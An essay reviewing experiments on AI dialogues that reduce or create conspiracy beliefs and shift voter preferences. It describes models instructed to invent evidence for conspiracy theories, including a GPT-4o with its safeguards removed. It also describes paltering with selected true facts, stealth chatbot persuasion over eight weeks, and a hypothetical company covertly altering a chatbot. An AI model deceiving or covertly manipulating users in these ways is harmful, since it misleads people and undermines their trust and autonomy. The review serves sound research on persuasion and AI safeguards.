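The effects for breaking news are about half the size of those for older theories. After the assassination attempt on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI used factual rebuttal less than it did with older theories, and more often pointed out how much was still unknown and urged people to rely on credible sources. The researchers suggest that this worked because the beliefs had not yet "hardened" and the believers had little evidence of their own. If so, showing people that they have little evidence may be enough to weaken a belief. The AI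 can also get breaking news wrong, and in 34 of the conversations about Kirk it claimed that he had not been murdered.

The evidence that the scepticism carried over to later events is mixed. Two months after the first experiment, following a second attempt on Trump's life, those who had been through the debunking dialogue had about half the odds of believing that only a powerful few would learn the truth. But only 270 of the original believers answered that survey. In the larger, preregistered follow-up to the Kirk experiment, the dialogue had no significant effect on conspiracy beliefs about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) likewise found no lasting improvement in people's ability to judge claims for themselves.

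The antisemitism study is a harder test of the evidence account, since prejudice gives people a motive to believe. The conversations, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, worked about as well as those in 2024, though less well for the people who believed most strongly in antisemitic theories overall. About five weeks later, the researchers surveyed 896 of the participants again and estimated how much of the change had lasted:

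belief later − belief before = a + p × (belief after − belief before) + c × (belief before)

The estimate of p was 0.49, where 1 would mean that everyone kept all of their immediate change and 0 that none of it lasted. Average belief in the dialogue group fell from 82.3 to 67.4 and had risen only to 70.3 at the follow-up. Taken alone, those averages make the change look more lasting than the estimate does, but belief in the control group had also fallen by then.

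Rabb and colleagues also asked participants how favourably they viewed Jews. The dialogue made no difference overall, but among the 266 participants who began with an unfavourable view, ratings rose by 7.3 points more than in the control group. A month later, a direct comparison of the groups no longer showed a significant effect. Correcting a false belief may therefore reduce prejudice in some people, at least for a while.

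In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of argument on 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had marred the 2020 election. One AI tailored its information to each person's claims, and another tailored its arguments to their values. Both reduced belief more than an unrelated chat or a bare statement that the claim was wrong, and their effects did not differ significantly. If loyalty were the main obstacle, the appeal to values should have worked better than the information. Belief fell most among the strongest deniers, but theirs also had the most room to fall.

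Results on climate change vary more between research teams. In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, Czarnek, Costello and colleagues studied 1,947 people who had described their main reservation about climate change, such as a belief that its causes are natural. The AI dialogue weakened these reservations, while a standard message about the scientific consensus had no significant effect on them. The dialogue also did more than the message to make people willing to accept sacrifices, but it worked less well on Republicans. After a month, 35% to 40% of the effect remained. An independent Australian study found only small and inconsistent changes that tended to fade, according to Scimex's *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?* This may be because the Australian team targeted general scepticism rather than specific reservations, a difference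 noted in *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026).

There is little evidence that these dialogues change behaviour. People who say they would accept sacrifices for the climate may not make them. The Kirk experiment found no effect on support for political violence, though few participants supported it to begin with. Other beliefs can also be harder to change than conspiracy theories. In Boissin and colleagues' experiment, belief in other poorly supported claims, such as pseudoscience, fell by only about 5 points, half as much as belief in conspiracy theories.

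### Which believers change their minds

In 2020 Pennycook, James Allan Cheyne, Derek Koehler and Jonathan Fugelsang published an eight-item scale of actively open-minded thinking about evidence, which measures whether people think beliefs should change in response to evidence. In three studies with 1,692 participants, people who scored low were more likely to accept conspiratorial and paranormal claims. If the dialogues work through evidence, people who score high should change their minds more.

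The dialogues appear to work better on people who are more open-minded. *Just the facts* reanalyses 623 participants from 2024 who had completed a six-item scale of open-mindedness. The effect of the AI dialogue was 3.7 points larger for each standard deviation of open-mindedness, though it was still 12.2 points for people one standard deviation below average. Participants filled in the scale about 12 days after the conversation, so some may have called themselves open-minded because they had changed their minds. But average scores were about the same in the dialogue and control groups, which makes this less likely.

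*Overconfidently conspiratorial*, by Pennycook, Jabin Binnendyk and Rand (2025), covers eight studies with 4,181 Americans. Conspiracy believers overestimated how well they did on tests of numeracy and perception, even after the researchers allowed for their actual scores. They also greatly overestimated how many people agreed with them. A majority of participants believed the conspiracy claims only 12% of the time, but believers thought they were in the majority 93% of the time.

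Overconfidence could make people harder or easier to persuade. Those who overrate their own judgement may dismiss a challenge, but those who wrongly think that most others agree with them may seldom have heard a serious objection, so a good one could have a large effect. Study 2 of *Just the facts*, with 903 participants, offers only indirect tests of these predictions. People who had often heard counterarguments changed their minds about as much as those who had not, which counts against the idea that novelty alone explains the effect. But those who thought the counterarguments they had heard were weak changed less. Having friends and relatives who shared the belief made no detectable difference. A direct test would measure overconfidence before the conversation.

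### Objections and replies

One objection is that a static text might persuade people as well as a dialogue does. In 2022 Sacha Altay and colleagues found that a chatbot defending genetically modified food was no more persuasive than a list of its arguments. Study 2 of *Just the facts* partly supports this. A single message from GPT-5.2, written in response to the participant's own reasons, kept an estimated 79% of the effect of a full dialogue, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%, so the back-and-forth is not essential. Generic text did much worse. In the Trump and Kirk experiments, the fact sheet reduced belief by only about one point more than the chat about cats and dogs did. Tailoring is the most likely reason, but none of these experiments gave participants a message written for someone else, which would have isolated its effect.

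Facts also seem to work on strongly held beliefs, though less well, at least among people who take online surveys. In Study 1, belief fell even among the fifth of participants who had been most certain. In Study 2, the effect was 9.8 points for people who called their theory very or extremely important to them and 14.7 points for the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 2024 experiment found a much smaller effect among those who rated their theory as most important.

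Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, object to the method itself. In the 2024 experiment, the AI wrote 1.4 million words of argument from a one-paragraph instruction, so the researchers did not control what each participant read. Average scores also don't show how participants understood the AI. In the transcripts, Wardle and colleagues found participants who dismissed it as naive or gullible. One wrote, "I'm sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses." Wardle's team worries that such conversations may strengthen a belief or make people distrust AI in general.

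Random assignment addresses part of this, because it gives a fair estimate of an instruction's average effect even when every conversation is different. Similar instructions have also worked with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. But Wardle and colleagues are right that averages leave out a lot. In Study 1 of *Just the facts*, excluding the no-facts version, 474 of the 1,058 people whose explanations the researchers analysed had not lowered their belief at all. The quotations show that some people resist angrily, but not how many, or whether their beliefs grew stronger as a result. Interviews and longer follow-ups with these participants would help answer both questions.

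Wardle and colleagues also raise ethical concerns. Researchers often publish full transcripts, and what people disclose in them may identify them even without their names. Costello's team redacted personal information, but this is not standard practice. Wardle and colleagues want clear rules for such data and an independent board to advise on when researchers should try to change people's beliefs at all. One reassuring result is that researchers don't need to hide what the AI is trying to do. When the dialogue was open about its aim, belief still fell by 9.1 points, not reliably less than in the standard version.

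## AI dialogues that promote falsehoods or candidates

If people change their minds because an AI gives them evidence, the AI might also persuade them of falsehoods, since they can rarely check its claims while they chat. True claims usually have better evidence, which should make them more persuasive if people can tell strong arguments from weak ones. But an AI that is free to lie can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing.

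Costello, Pennycook, Rand and colleagues tested this in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. The first version, from January 2026, reported three experiments. This report uses the July revision, which adds a fourth and covers 3,996 Americans in all. It also clarifies that the third experiment had no preregistration of its own, although the January abstract described all three as preregistered.

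### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only those who rated their belief in it between 25 and 75. They then randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued for the theory (bunking) or against it (debunking). Starting with undecided people made the comparison fair, because committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways. In Study 1, the researchers told both AIs to make the most compelling case they could and allowed them to invent evidence.

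Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Among 1,092 participants, bunking raised belief by about 14 points and debunking lowered it by about 12. The sizes of these effects were not statistically different. One participant's belief in "chemtrails", the theory that governments secretly spray chemicals from aircraft, rose from 49 to 99 after the dialogue.

On average, debunking changed belief no more than bunking did. But very large changes were more common after debunking, with belief shifting by 40 points or more in 16% of the debunking group and about half that share of the bunking group. Debunking more often led people to abandon a theory, while bunking more often convinced them that it might have some merit. The researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, and participants started slightly above 50, which left a little more room for belief to fall than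 to rise. However, the pattern also appeared in the later experiments.

Study 2 repeated the test with the standard, publicly available GPT-4o. Bunking raised belief by about 12 points and debunking lowered it by about 13, so OpenAI's safeguards made no detectable difference. In both studies, participants thought the bunking AI's arguments were stronger and more novel than the debunking AI's, perhaps because it agreed with something they already half believed. That finding is uncertain because an analysis of all four experiments in the July version found that people rated the debunking AI slightly higher.

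After the bunking conversations, the researchers told participants that the AI had probably given them false information. A second AI, which had the full transcript, then rebutted the false claims. In Study 1 this lowered belief by 17.7 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The new beliefs were therefore easy to correct, at least when the correction came immediately and from an AI that had the transcript. Because the researchers corrected all participants before they left, the experiments cannot show how long the effect of bunking would have lasted.

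### The truth constraint and paltering

In Study 3, with 818 participants, the researchers no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. Under this instruction, bunking raised belief by only about 4.6 points, while debunking still lowered it by about 11.

Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model did not do as instructed. In about 15% of the bunking conversations it failed to argue for the theory, often because it began setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points on average. When the model did argue for the theory, it was about 64% as effective as in Study 2, which is roughly 7.6 points. Putting the two together gives

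0.85 × 7.6 − 0.15 × 14.4 ≈ 4.3 points

which is close to the observed result. The researchers put most of the drop down to non-compliance, but on these figures weaker arguments account for somewhat more of it. They reduced the effect from about 12 points to 7.6, and non-compliance took it down the rest of the way.

The remaining effect came largely from paltering, which means misleading someone by selecting and arranging true statements. For example, an AI could accurately describe the CIA's MK Ultra experiments and the secrecy around them, then leave the reader to conclude that the government controls people's minds today. A fact-checker checking each statement separately would find no errors. Even in the first two studies, where the AI could lie, the most accurate quarter of bunking conversations raised belief by about 11 points.

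This complicates Pennycook's 2024 conclusion that evidence matters more than psychologists had thought, because the AI selects the evidence people respond to. Someone who weighs true facts sensibly can still reach a false conclusion if the AI leaves out an important one.

### Differences between models

Study 4 tested four of the most advanced models then available on 1,272 people. The researchers left the companies' safeguards in place but again allowed the models to invent evidence.

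| Model | Followed the instruction to bunk | False claims when bunking | Change in belief after bunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 points |

An AI fact-checker scored each claim from 0 to 100, and claims scoring below 40 counted as false. Claude made false claims about half as often as Grok and Gemini but was at least as persuasive, which is further evidence that bunking does not depend on constant lying. When told to debunk, Claude, Grok and Gemini lowered belief by 17 to 25 points.

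GPT-5.2 argued against the conspiracy theory in 62.5% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote it, and refused outright in another 15.6%. A company can therefore build a powerful model that mostly will not promote conspiracy theories, but GPT-5.2 was the only one of the four models tested that behaved this way. Newer models may behave differently.

FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation whose researchers worked on the bunking experiments, has also tested whether models will try to persuade people on harmful topics. Its page *Gordon Pennycook* lists this work among his publications. In 2025 the team found that it was easy to get leading models to argue for harmful beliefs or illegal acts. In February 2026 it tested newer models on topics such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied on the most extreme topics, while Gemini 3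 Pro complied with almost every request. Yet Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always agreed to promote a conspiracy theory, which shows that good safeguards against one kind of harm do not guarantee safeguards against another.

When the researchers pooled the four experiments, they found that people who trusted AI more shifted their views more in both directions, while frequent users of AI were more resistant. Political identity made no reliable difference to how easily people were persuaded.

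### Why posting changed less than belief

In Study 4, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. Nobody published the posts, because the researchers did not want to spread conspiracy theories.

After debunking, the share of people willing to post in favour of their theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. After bunking, the share willing to post in favour rose by only 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4 with Gemini, and none of these increases was statistically significant. Yet bunking by these models had changed private belief about as much as debunking had.

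The most likely explanation is that people are cautious about what they post. Doubting a theory is a good reason to keep quiet about it, but people who have come to half believe one may still not want to risk their reputation by promoting it. Debunking also had the larger effect on posting among people whose private belief had not moved in the AI's direction, so changed beliefs don't fully explain the difference.

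This fits Pennycook's view that most people would rather not spread falsehoods. People in his headline experiments often spread them anyway because they were not thinking about accuracy. Participants in this study had just spent about ten minutes discussing whether a claim was true, which may have had the same effect as an accuracy prompt. They were unsure of their theory and were only imagining a post, so the result may not apply to committed believers with an audience.

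### Persuading voters

Conspiracy theories are usually false, but fact-checking can't settle which candidate deserves to win an election. In the *Nature* paper *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI dialogues could change people's preferences between candidates. Pennycook and Rand were its senior authors.

Participants rated their preference between the two leading candidates from 0 to 100, where 100 meant full support for the more right-wing one. They then chatted with an AI that the researchers had randomly assigned to support one of the candidates. The AI had instructions to be respectful and factual, and participants knew it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). As in the 2024 experiment, the analysis adjusted for each person's initial rating. The table shows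 the gap in ratings that the conversations created between people who talked to opposing AIs.

| | United States | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Harris and Trump | Carney and Poilievre | Trzaskowski and Nawrocki |
| Participants | 2,306 | 1,530 | 2,118 |
| Gap between the two AIs | 2.9 points | 10.0 points | 9.9 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 2.0 to 3.7 | 7.5 to 12.6 | 6.7 to 13.2 |
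| Reduction in the gap when the AI avoided facts | Not tested | 5.9 points | 7.7 points |

The AIs mainly changed the minds of people who had opposed the candidate being promoted. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, about four times the effect of traditional political advertisements. The pro-Trump AI moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. About a third of the effect on American voters remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published with the study (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

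One likely reason for the smaller American effect is that most Americans already had firm views of Trump and Harris. An experiment on a less familiar question supports this. Before Massachusetts voted on legalising psychedelic drugs, the researchers had AIs argue for or against the measure. Among the 193 participants without strong views, those who talked to the AI arguing for it and those who talked to the AI arguing against it ended up 22.7 points apart.

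As in *Just the facts*, the dialogues lost most of their persuasive effect when the AI could not use facts. The gap shrank to 4.2 points in Canada and 2.2 in Poland. Personalising the arguments mattered less. In Poland, a version without personalisation was not significantly less persuasive than the standard one, though participants in both had chosen the policy issue to discuss.

Most of the AIs' claims were accurate, but in all three countries the AI supporting the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate ones. On a 100-point accuracy scale, the difference was 22.5 points in the United States, 6.3 in Poland and 4.7 in Canada. Lin and colleagues had 12 other models write opening replies to American participants, and all 12 were less accurate when supporting Trump.

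The researchers tested the AI fact-checker for bias on 207 news articles. Its ratings agreed with the average of three professional fact-checkers more closely than the professionals agreed with one another. The researchers also showed 80 of its verdicts from the American experiment to a balanced group of Democrats and Republicans, and the group's average rating favoured the fact-checker for all 80.

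According to Waldron, Pennycook pointed out that the imbalance mirrors a familiar finding that right-wing social media users share more inaccurate information than left-wing users. Models learn from human writing, so they may have picked up more inaccurate arguments for the right, but the experiments did not test where the errors came from. Despite its inaccuracy, the pro-Trump AI moved opponents less than the pro-Harris AI did.

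In a companion paper in *Science*, "The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI", Kobi Hackenburg, Rand and colleagues, including researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Vargiu and Nai explain that training models to persuade and telling them to include many facts made them more persuasive but less accurate.

### For good or ill

Pennycook's 2024 prediction was about shifting beliefs that lack good evidence. The bunking experiments showed that an AI can also create such beliefs, and he and his co-authors now call persuasive power "fundamentally dual-use". They think companies could build models that favour the truth, but only with deliberate design and public oversight. Their results support this, since the truth constraint worked and GPT-5.2 mostly refused to bunk, while the other companies' ordinary safeguards did little.

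Rand has put more emphasis on the risks of political persuasion. He told Waldron that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission" and that the challenge was to limit the harm and help people recognise and resist AI persuasion. He noted that a chatbot can persuade only people who choose to talk to it.

### Influence outside experiments

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, broadens that last point in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). He accepts that AI can change minds in experiments, but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Researchers pay participants to read what the AI writes, whereas a campaign has to win people's attention first. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, once the cost of reaching people is included, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, against $100 for traditional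 methods, which is a useful but not revolutionary saving for a campaign.

Rival messages are another obstacle. Vargiu and Nai point out that voters outside an experiment hear many competing arguments and can ignore any of them. Participants in the voter experiments heard only one AI, with no opponent to answer it.

Some evidence suggests that AI persuasion can change behavior as well as survey answers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at persuading people to donate real money to Save the Children. AI also beat champion debaters at changing people's views. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI only when the researchers limited it to human typing speeds and message lengths, which suggests that much of its advantage comes from how much information it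 can supply. But people in these experiments had also agreed to have the conversation, so the results don't address Simon's point about attention.

Kalla (2026) ran an eight-week field experiment with 3,160 people, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Some participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

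Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. The result confirms both parts of Simon's argument, as AI was very persuasive when people listened to its whole case but had little effect when it had to wait for the subject to come up. The second approach may have had little effect only because the subject came up too rarely in ordinary use, but a campaign would face the same difficulty.

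Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI were so persuasive, its effects should already be visible, since every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) also doubts that AI's advantage extends to the real world, but warns that persuasive ability is much harder to measure than mathematical or cybersecurity skill. Covert influence would also be hard to detect, so the lack of visible cases is weaker evidence than Kalla's experiment.

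Small effects could still matter if they reached enough people. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, which can be enough to decide a close race. A company that quietly altered a popular chatbot would not need to attract an audience, because people already use it. If Kalla's one-point shift is real and carries over to votes, such a company could have as much influence as a large advertising campaign.
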